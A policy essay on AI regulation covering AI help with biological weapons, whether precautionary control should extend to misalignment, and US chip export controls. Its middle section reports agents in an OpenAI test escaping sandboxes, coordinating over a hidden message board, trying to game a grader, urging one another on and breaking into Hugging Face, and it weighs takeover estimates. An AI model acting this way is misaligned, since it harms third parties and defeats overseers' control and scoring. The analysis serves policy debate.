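All this would matter little in practice if AI models gave no real help with weapons. The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026. In summer 2025, the researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) or only the internet. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code, without making anything dangerous. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

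Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI might have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group.

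The other results slightly favored the models. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about people who already have laboratory training.

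AI companies' tests of knowledge have given more worrying results. In the tests described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), its safety report on the model, novices who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% with the model's help and 25% with only the internet. The laboratory trial suggests that much of the difficulty of making a weapon comes after the planning. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping with novel chemical or biological weapons. A company's assessment of its own product deserves some caution, though this one is unfavorable to the product. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

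Criminal law is least able to deter the well-resourced groups in Anthropic's warning, since they include foreign governments and organised terrorists. A shortage of skills and materials still seems to hold novices back. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, judges that such physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening, partly because of unscreened DNA vendors and open-source models.

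On this evidence, Andreessen may have been right that the models of 2023 needed no special rule against biological misuse, because pathogens are difficult to make and governments already control the dangerous samples in advance. Advocates who want models to stay unregulated have a strong interest in preserving those controls and extending them to every company that sells synthetic DNA.

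## Whether the exception covers AI misalignment

Several light-touch advocates see a weaker case for ex ante control of misalignment than of misuse. They worry about what criminals and hostile governments will do with AI, and think it a mistake to fear the systems themselves. But their usual remedies under existing law depend on finding a guilty person, and in a case of misalignment there may not be one. That could be a reason to accept ex ante control more readily for misalignment than for misuse.

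### Who treats misuse and misalignment differently

Marc Andreessen draws the sharpest line between misuse and other AI risks. In a passage of his 2023 essay reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), he rejected four of the five risks people most often raise about AI and accepted only misuse. He wanted no new rules against misuse either, so the distinction did not change the policy he favored.

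*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), an article in the Breakthrough Institute's magazine, Breakthrough Journal, takes a similar view of the danger. "p(doom)" is a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. The two writers describe themselves as long-standing proponents of technological progress with no special expertise in AI. They call AI models "powerful tools" that governments, terrorists and criminals could use to do terrible damage, and they want developers and governments to account for that. But they call misalignment an "incoherent" concept.

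Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, attacks the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-like general abilities, in *The Myth of AGI*. The *Journal of Cyber Policy* published his argument as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), with a subtitle that calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts" digital governance.

Other advocates of light regulation don't separate misuse from misalignment. Vitalik Buterin's caution about superintelligent AI extends to people losing control of it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's allowance for existential risks depends on how bad the harm is, so it would apply whether a terrorist or a faulty model caused the harm.

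### Thierer's two doubts

Adam Thierer comes closest to treating the two differently in policy. In his June 2023 study for the R Street Institute, he accepts some precaution against autonomous weapons, meaning drones and other armed robots that select their own targets, but rejects the proposals for controlling superintelligence. He writes that everyone would agree that the risks of killer robots are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and that some regulation based on the precautionary principle may be required to avoid them.

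When he turns to superintelligence, he changes his ground for an exception from the severity of the harm to how easily the technology can be controlled. Armed drones, he writes, are "both tangible and trackable", whereas calls for global steps to address superintelligence are a "far more open-ended and ambitious challenge". In his usual test, "tangible" describes the harm and distinguishes broken bones from hurt feelings. Here it describes the weapon, which an inspector can find. "Open-ended" describes the work of governing superintelligence, and he makes no claim at that point about how dangerous superintelligence is.

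Thierer does have some doubts about the risk. He complains that people talk about "AI risk" and "existential risk" without defining them, and he warns against threat inflation. He also recalls that in 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted the end of human life within the century unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. But Thierer never argues that superintelligent systems would be safe, or explains why their developers should expect to control them. The study focuses instead on the remedy, mainly on whether global control is practical and whether it could create even bigger risks.

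Most of his evidence is also about the remedy. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built up a huge biological weapons programme. More than thirty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, never signed the treaty against land mines. In early 2023, inspectors reported that about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had gone missing in Libya. If governments can't keep track of drums of uranium, he thinks they can hardly keep track of software. He also cites Tyler Cowen's argument that the United States has no real choice but to stay ahead of China and Russia, because neither plans to stop.

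A serious accident should change Thierer's mind about control if he rejected it because the risk seemed fanciful. If he instead thought no remedy would work, an accident would worry him more without making him any keener on regulation, though a better remedy should persuade him.

Much of what Thierer says against remedies for superintelligence also counts against controlling weapons. He reports that Russia, the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel all oppose a ban on killer robots, and the civilian technology behind them is widely available. He nevertheless thinks it may be worth restricting access to key components, deterring people who would misuse the weapons, and assessing risks more carefully. For superintelligence, he mostly considers more extreme remedies: pauses, bans and worldwide surveillance. He also discusses a domestic rule that would treat AI as unlawful until its developers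 showed that it was harmless, but rejects it because of the harm to innovation. He offers voluntary standards, audits and perhaps an international body modelled on the IAEA as a middle course between that rule and doing nothing.

His exception for weapons already covers some cases of misalignment. An armed robot is dangerous partly because nobody directs each shot, so it could kill people its owner meant to spare. His comment about tangible and catastrophic risks comes just after a mention of "Terminator-esque scenarios", and in the Terminator films the machines turn on their makers. He also suggests that it may be worth trying to deter "runaway AI" scenarios involving autonomous weapons.

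### Whether the risk is speculative

The simplest reason to leave misalignment out of the exception is that it has never caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely one is. An essay in the British magazine New Humanist gives some of their estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within thirty years at 10% without strong regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought an asteroid strike was more likely. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligence, if developed, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century.

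Such wide disagreement is a good reason to distrust any one figure, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Suppose that the chance of extinction is only a hundredth of the survey's median, or 0.05% over the century. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is

$$0.0005 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 4{,}000{,}000 \text{ deaths,}$$

or 40,000 a year, slightly more than die on American roads. Of course, this is no better than the guess that went into it. A sceptic can reply that anyone can make up a 0.05% risk for anything, which is why the Breakthrough writers ask people to spell out the path to a catastrophe and the mathematics behind the estimate.

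The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Thierer cites in a footnote. Carlsmith estimated the chance of each step by 2070, given the steps before it:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act by themselves | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
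| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power permanently | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. All six are judgements, but a sceptic can say which one they think is too high.

Calling the risk speculative also doesn't distinguish misalignment from misuse. Nobody has used an AI model to kill on a mass scale either, and a laboratory trial of novices found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025. People worry about AI-assisted terrorism because they can see how it might happen. If a plausible mechanism is enough for misuse, it should be enough for misalignment too.

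### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, with reduced safeguards, to see what they could do. The tests ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the agents responsible ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released.

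Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

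Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they were trying to get a passing mark by fooling the program that would score their work. They believed it would check how they had found their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the program worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's scoring program didn't make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

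OpenAI partly blamed its own training, which had rewarded some of the increasingly elaborate cheating by agents in earlier runs. This may have made the model more likely to cheat again. Impossible tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the test's tasks (198 of 898), but those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Both reports rely heavily on records that OpenAI provided. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside investigators' report, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for the work. Even so, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) was billed in its headline as an account of what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

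OpenAI called the agents' behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot" because the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, also called it a major warning shot on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and said it might be the last. But a Breakthrough Journal article argued that there was little evidence the agents had acted "of their own volition". It blamed training that rewarded cheating, impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets, a poorly secured sandbox and the decision to turn off safeguards.

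The incident is good evidence that AI agents can use harmful means that nobody intended, and can cooperate in doing so. It is weak evidence that they could overpower humanity. A reader of the reports might raise the third estimate in Carlsmith's calculation from 40% to 60% and the fourth from 65% to 80%. This would nearly double the total, from about 5% to about 9.5%. But the total also depends on the other steps, and a break-in that exposed limited private data has little bearing on them.

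### Whether a machine needs a will

Andreessen's main objection is that machines can't want anything. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error", because AI is not a living being that evolved over billions of years to fight for survival (quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023)). In the summary that Fortune (2023) printed, he wrote that AI "doesn't have goals" and will no more come alive than your toaster will. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes a longer version, in which he describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control.

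Andreessen is right that people readily imagine software has feelings and motives it doesn't have. He is also right that the animal drive to survive came from evolution, so nobody should assume that an AI system has it. But he concludes that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and he gives no argument for that step. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, written by an investor who admires Andreessen, says he packed an impressive number of questionable assumptions into one sentence.

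A chess program can win without being alive or hating its opponent, because it keeps choosing moves that lead to checkmate and finds new ones when its opponent blocks the old ones. A toaster, by contrast, stops when someone unplugs it. The OpenAI agents behaved more like the chess program. When OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the system that the agents had used for messages, they wiped the message board without fully understanding what it was, and agents soon set up another.

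The evolutionary argument is also weaker than it looks, because training is a selection process too. It strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, whether or not the developers would approve of it. A model selected for passing tests can do harm without having been selected for survival, since breaking into another company can be a way to pass a test. As for people controlling AI, somebody at OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents at any moment that week, but for most of it nobody there knew there was anything to stop.

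Mueller argues that scenarios in which AGI destroys humanity rest on three connected mistakes: assuming that machine intelligence can be general, that a machine would have human-like goals and a wish to survive, and that superior calculation would give it unlimited power over the physical world. The objection to the third assumption is a serious one for extinction scenarios, because an AI system that designs a weapon still has to get someone or something to build it. But a catastrophe short of extinction needs neither general intelligence nor unlimited power. The Breakthrough writers also consider extinction the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived.

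Those writers explain the agents' cheating much as OpenAI does. They say that training rewarded approaches that produced results, including some the trainers had not intended, and that the agents then used those approaches in new situations. This is a clear description of how misalignment can happen without consciousness or volition, even though they reject the word "misalignment".

They call the concept incoherent for two reasons. First, people call a model misaligned both when it obeys a request to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys instructions by hacking a website to find an answer. That is a fair complaint about loose language, but separating misuse from misalignment solves it. Asking for the weapon is misuse, while hacking that nobody asked for is misalignment. Second, people disagree about what they want from AI, so there is no single human will for it to follow. That is a hard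 problem for anyone who wants AI to serve humanity as a whole, but it hardly arises here, because neither the people running the tests nor the people at Hugging Face wanted the break-in.

### Whether customers will punish unsafe models

Someone can accept that models misbehave and still expect the market to deal with it. David Sacks, for example, argues that customers don't want unpredictable models. Thierer adds that developers want the public to accept their systems and are often in the best position to spot new risks. The Breakthrough writers see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards. They say every high-profile incident came from tests designed to push models to their limits, much as test pilots push prototype aircraft.

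OpenAI's response to the incident gives this argument some support. It quarantined the research model, delayed its most advanced training runs and began tightening isolation and monitoring. A company that sells AI to businesses has reason to avoid becoming known for losing control of its models.

But customers can punish only the products they see. No customer had bought the research model, and Hugging Face was not a customer for the test when it suffered the break-in. Markets also reward models that get results, and a model that cheats undetected looks like one that is good at its job. If software passes every test, the customer may not check whether the model wrote good code or tampered with the tests.

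Learning from mistakes requires people to recognise them in time to correct them, a condition Robert Goodin thought nuclear power failed to meet. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to discover what its agents had been doing.

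The comparison with test flights also supports ex ante control. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it flies, and pilots must normally test it over open water or sparsely populated areas. Engineers learn a great deal from prototypes that fail, but regulators first require precautions to protect people on the ground.

### Whether every remedy is worse

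Thierer's objections to proposed remedies are the most persuasive part of the case against control, at least for the remedies he discusses. Nick Bostrom's proposals include constant surveillance to catch anyone building something catastrophic. Thierer asks who would run such a system and how it would reach every laboratory in the world, and he quotes an analyst who calls global totalitarianism itself an existential risk. He also warns that if treaties fail, governments may turn to sabotage, which could lead to war. The United States and Israel probably used sabotage when the Stuxnet virus damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant.

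A New Humanist article makes a related argument about democracy. Frightened governments pass emergency laws and then keep them after the fear has passed, so the writer wants AI laws to be open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the magazine that the world had decades to respond to climate change but may not have as long for AI. That is a reason to act early, but such arguments also worry the writer, because governments are least likely to debate a law properly in an emergency.

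Both objections are much weaker against narrow rules. New Humanist reports that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked governments to concentrate on the few most powerful systems and protect low-risk uses and research. A rule might require the largest developers to isolate dangerous tests, record what their agents do and report serious escapes. Such a rule wouldn't need a world government or stop anyone from releasing a useful product. Legislators could make it expire after two years unless they renewed it, as Thierer recommends for new technology rules.

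The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI misbehaviour. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they would retrain models without parts of the data to see what caused the behaviour. These investigations would be expensive and would expose trade secrets, but they are the sort of learning from accidents that Wildavsky thought made people safer.

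A bad rule could easily make things worse. If regulators banned tests of models with reduced safeguards, developers would know less about what their models can do, and would probably find out when criminals misused them. A sensible rule would set standards for how to run dangerous tests but leave developers free to run them.

As with misuse, rules for companies can't control models that anyone can download, and OpenAI expects open-source models to have comparable capabilities soon. The rules also wouldn't bind a laboratory in a country that ignored them. To prevent harm in either case, a government would probably have to control the hardware. But Thierer's argument against a remedy that covers everyone doesn't apply to one that covers the companies now running the most dangerous tests.

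### Harm without a culprit

The incident doesn't fit the misuse category, because OpenAI's staff meant no harm and were trying to measure a danger. One could reasonably accuse the company of carelessness, since it gave the agents hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, but the measures that stop malicious users do little about carelessness. The table compares the biology graduate who asked a chatbot about a pathogen with OpenAI's agents.

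| Measure | The graduate | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for the user | May deter him, if he fears prison | There was no malicious user |
| Checks on customers | Could keep him out | There was no customer |
| Models that refuse dangerous requests | Could deny him help | OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test |
| Monitoring of what models do | Could reveal his plan | Could have revealed the message board earlier |
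| Isolation of the computers | Wouldn't help, because he is an ordinary customer | Could have prevented the attack if it had worked |
| Damages after the harm | His victims would struggle to prove their case | Hugging Face could seek compensation for its losses |

An advocate who accepts only rules about users would leave the case in the right-hand column almost entirely to lawsuits. Lawsuits may be good enough for a break-in on this scale, but they are a poor answer to a catastrophe because no company could pay for the damage.

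Scott Sumner, Matt Ridley and Alex Tabarrok want stricter rules for virus laboratories because they worry about accidents. Their exception doesn't depend on malice, since a virus has no intentions, so anyone who accepts it can't exclude AI misalignment just because software has no will. They could still exclude it because they think the danger is much smaller, as Ridley does, or because they think no rule would work. Tabarrok argues that inspections are practical because relatively few laboratories do the dangerous research. The same argument applies to frontier AI, which only a few companies can currently develop.

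Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. OpenAI found that its agents did not always distrust goals that other agents passed to them. In one case, an agent hesitated because it recognised that it shouldn't attack a real company, and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. A criminal who found a message board like the one these agents used could post the same instruction.

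## Export controls on AI chips

Governments cannot recall an AI model that people have already copied, but they can try to limit who gets the hardware to train the next one. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to do this to China by requiring companies to get a licence before exporting the most powerful chips there. For most of that time, officials presumed that they would refuse applications. Some advocates of permissionless innovation support this requirement for advance approval, for reasons that may or may not also support rules on the same chips at home.

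### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, sets the rules. It leaves most chips alone and identifies the rest mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, explains the measure in Hyperdimensional's *Diffusion Confusion*, a January 2025 post in his newsletter. Take the greatest number of multiply-and-add calculations that a chip can do in a second, multiply it by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and double the result. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, can do about 495 trillion of these calculations a second with 16-bit numbers. BIS counts in trillions, so the H100 scores

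$$2 \times 495 \times 16 \approx 15{,}840.$$

Since October 2023, the US has required a licence to export data-centre chips to China if they score 4,800 or more on a measure called total processing performance. Some slower chips also need a licence if their performance is high for their size. The threshold is close to the performance of some consumer hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scored about 5,300, so the company made a slightly slower version for Chinese customers.

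How much a licence requirement restricts sales depends on how officials review the applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without presuming an answer.

### From the first rule to the diffusion rule

The first rule, of October 2022, relied partly on how fast chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia soon sold Chinese firms the A800 and H800, which could calculate as fast as its leading chips but had slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rule to cover both chips. Nvidia then offered the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,400 but very fast memory. Memory speed doesn't count towards TPP but matters a lot for running trained models, so the H20 suited that work well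 and needed no licence.

Chinese companies could also order chips through Singapore or rent time on them in Southeast Asia. In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule to close these routes. Ball describes its three tiers of countries. Close allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other adversaries could buy nothing the rule controlled. In the remaining countries, where most people live, a company could import about 27 million TPP a year, or some 1,700 H100s, with little difficulty. Larger orders needed approval from officials in four departments and counted against a cap for each country equal to 50,000 H100s.

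The rule also required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, unless the developer had published them. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives 15 May 2025 as the deadline for complying with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

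### The H20, the H200 and rented chips

The Trump administration changed its policy on sales to China itself more than once. According to *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to a Senate committee, the administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in December agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The H200 matches the H100's TPP score and has faster memory. David Feith worked on technology and national security for Trump's National Security Council and is now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

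The BIS rule of 15 January 2026 put the H200 decision into effect. Chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second now get case-by-case review for export from the United States to China. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that American customers need. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. The number of a given chip sent to China may not exceed half the number that American users have. The chips must pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government takes 25% of their value, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

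The defence think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that the cap could let China acquire almost 900,000 H200-class chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy to China* called the rule "strategically incoherent". If officials apply the rule's conditions faithfully, they will probably block most sales, because American companies want more chips than Nvidia can supply. If officials apply them loosely, the conditions will not reduce the danger that the rule acknowledges.

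Chinese companies could still rent the advanced American chips they couldn't buy. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a blog post by export lawyers in the National Law Review, recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips, largely to serve Chinese customers remotely. The think tank FDD (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department acknowledged that suspending the diffusion rule had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year.

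A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will give companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s). The requirement can also apply to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to such customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally rescinds the diffusion rule. The rule also drops the control on model weights.

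### Supporters, opponents and those in between

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the controls. In his congressional testimony on the 2025 budget, *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition*, he asked for the full \$223.4 million that the Bureau of Industry and Security had requested, an increase of about \$43 million. He justified the money by the bureau's mission, which includes keeping the United States ahead in strategic technology, so his reason is mainly to protect that lead.

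Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank close to the progress studies movement, thought in April 2025 that the H20 controls were overdue. TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), a summary of an interview with him, reports that he wanted a government team to foresee bottlenecks six months ahead, before companies could stockpile chips. Calls for faster and earlier regulation are unusual in a movement that generally criticizes permit requirements.

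Ball's position is less clear. In January 2025 he wrote that the 2022 controls might prove to be either the wisest or the most disastrous decision of Biden's presidency. He compared them with Britain's eighteenth-century bans on exporting textile machines and on the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater brought knowledge of the machines to America anyway, and within decades American mills equalled British ones. Ball still doubted that the United States had a choice, because American companies were short of chips and he didn't think politicians would tolerate large sales to China during the shortage.

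In *Export Control Loopholes*, his November 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Ball (2025) called for stricter controls on the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the lithography machines that print fine circuits. Its most advanced type has been off limits to China since 2019, but some machines of the older type still reach Chinese firms, and Ball said that every AI chip Huawei makes depends on them. He feared that China would catch up and then use subsidised chips to drive American companies out of business. If diplomacy failed, he wanted Washington to apply its own controls to foreign machines that use American technology.

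David Sacks also occupies a middle position. Saleem reported in *House CCP Committee's Chair* that the White House AI adviser defended resuming H20 sales to China in July 2025, while the chairman of the House committee on China objected. Sacks argued that a complete ban would hand Huawei the Chinese market. Yet Ball counts him among the officials who recognise the threat from ASML's older machines, so he apparently wants China to buy American chips without learning to make its own.

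In a brief, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that is often sceptical of regulation, observes that the case Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes for the controls assumes that AI will transform the world within two or three years. On that timeline, it argues, a temporary shortage of chips could matter a great deal, but if progress is slower, China has time to build its own chip industry and the controls may backfire.

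### Whether the reasons stop at the border

Protecting America's lead in AI is no reason to require licenses for chips sold at home. A company in Texas that buys 100,000 chips adds to that lead, so a supporter of the controls like Hammond can consistently want few restrictions on American buyers. The same reasoning applies to military advantage, but only up to a point, because a foreign army could gain as much from a stolen model as from the chips to train one. Anyone who supports the controls for military reasons should therefore at least consider compulsory security standards for American laboratories. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants stricter AI rules, has argued for such a requirement.

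Slowing dangerous capabilities is a different reason for export controls, because if a large training run could produce a model that nobody controls, it would be dangerous in Texas as well as in Shenzhen. Anyone who relies on this reason needs to explain why American developers should be free to do what the controls stop Chinese developers from doing. They might say that American companies are more careful or easier to hold to account, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an American company's systems. ICLE's point about timing makes the question harder to avoid, because the forecast that AI will soon be extremely powerful makes the chip controls urgent and also strengthens the case for controls on American developers.

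Hammond accepts part of this. In a 2024 list of theses on AI, he described temporary compute thresholds, used to pick out the leading laboratories for safety testing and disclosure, as about as light-touch as regulation gets. Ball's response in January 2025 was closer to alarm. The diffusion rule set security standards for foreign data centres that held American models, and he expected the same standards to spread to the United States, calling the rule "probably a backdoor to domestic policymaking". He noted that the controls had grown by close to a thousand pages in three years without a vote in Congress. He also worried that officials who regulate by counting chips would come to see better ways of training models as a threat to their power.

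Later events partly support Ball's fear. The Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule as too burdensome, then eighteen months later issued another rule that requires exporters to check who their customers' customers are. But it hasn't extended the licence requirement to chips that stay in the United States.

### Whether anyone can control compute

Thierer argued in his 2023 study that compute would be very hard to control. He was responding to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause on the largest AI experiments, which he thought would ultimately require regulating compute. He granted that AI development involves physical machines, but said it also depends on code, which is intangible and easily copied. He cited a 2016 article to show that people could do AI research at home on standard consumer hardware. He also quoted a Brookings Institution scholar who contrasted AI with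 nuclear weapons, saying that uranium and centrifuges are hard to obtain and have few uses, while data and computing power are "readily accessible" and have almost unlimited uses. Marc Andreessen made much the same contrast between AI and plutonium in June 2023.

Thierer was right about code, and the 2026 decision to drop the control on model weights fits his view. He was mostly wrong about hardware, at least for the largest models. Much of his evidence, such as Britain's £900 million plan for a research supercomputer and related facilities, shows how much governments wanted computing power, and they would hardly have spent so much on something anyone could buy for home use. The supply is also far more concentrated than he suggested, since one company makes the essential chipmaking machines and the world's best chips come mainly from Taiwan. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security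 policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that frontier developers assemble chips by the hundreds of thousands, and that China, which has also invested heavily in energy and talent, meaningfully lags only in compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits from the controls, but CNAS notes that Chinese AI companies also name the chip shortage as their critical bottleneck.

Smuggling shows that concentrated supply does not guarantee control. Fist estimated that about 100,000 controlled chips entered China illegally in 2024, while more than a million H20s arrived legally. If the smuggled chips were all H100s, they had a combined score of about 1.6 billion TPP, against 2.4 billion for the H20s, so smugglers supplied about two-thirds as much processing power as the legal H20 trade. The H200 licences may not end the smuggling. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's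 H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that smugglers will move on to more advanced models, and reports that a Russian technology company had obtained H200s by late 2025.

Legal exports are also hard to monitor. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judges that verifying who uses American chips in China is nearly impossible. The Chip Security Act, which was still before Congress in the spring of 2026, would require companies to verify the location of their exported chips. This would make chips somewhat easier to monitor, as seals do for containers of uranium, but an inspector who knows where a chip is still doesn't know what it is computing.

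Cheaper models are a bigger problem for the controls than smuggling. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million hours of work by H800 chips. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100. A Chinese firm could rent 750 such chips in Malaysia without reaching the threshold in the November 2026 rule, and with those it would need

$$\frac{2{,}800{,}000}{750} \approx 3{,}730 \text{ hours,}$$

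or about five months, if a smaller cluster wasted no more time than a larger one. The same 750 chips would need more than four years, even at their peak speed, for a run of $10^{26}$ operations, the size at which the diffusion rule began to control model weights. A threshold like this can keep a company from the frontier, but it can't stop someone from training the sort of model that was near the frontier two years earlier.

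Chinese laboratories can also train smaller models to imitate larger American ones, a technique called distillation, which Chhabra described as freeloading. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, so chip controls do little to keep a terrorist group from using a model it has downloaded. They are better suited to slowing a government or large company that wants to train the most capable models, though they may not stop it.

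### What the controls have cost

Nvidia has lost sales in China. Ahmed's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* puts its write-off after the April 2025 ban at \$5.5 billion, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia eventually lost its whole share of the Chinese market because of the freeze. But those lost sales hurt Nvidia less if it can sell the same factory output to other customers. Ball noted that America's leading AI companies were short of computing power even with the controls in place. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a worry that making H200s for China would take capacity away from better chips for American customers.

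The evidence of wasted cost is clearer for chipmaking machines. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are barred from selling many of their tools to China, while Ball testified that Tokyo Electron of Japan is allowed to sell functionally equivalent ones. Foreign competitors' Chinese sales jumped after the American controls, so in those cases the controls mostly moved the business to Japan. Ball called this "the worst of both worlds" and proposed extending the controls to more countries. An opponent of the controls could use the same facts to argue for removing them.

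The opponents' main strategic argument is that the controls push China to substitute its own chips for American ones. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told President Trump that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to go without them, according to Phenomenal World (2025), a magazine on political economy. Chinese customers who depend on Nvidia keep writing software for its products, and its revenue pays for the next generation of chips. Ahmed's article reported that Huawei's new chips had led the White House to allow H200 sales to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire, a former State Department official, argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

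It is uncertain how much the controls caused China's push for its own chips, because nobody can observe what China would have done without them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already aimed at self-reliance, and that Beijing restricts foreign firms as Chinese ones become capable. Ball thought in January 2025 that it was too late for easing the controls to change this, because China had already committed itself, and that more American chips would only help it in the meantime. If he is right, lifting the controls won't reverse China's shift to domestic chips, even if they sped it up.

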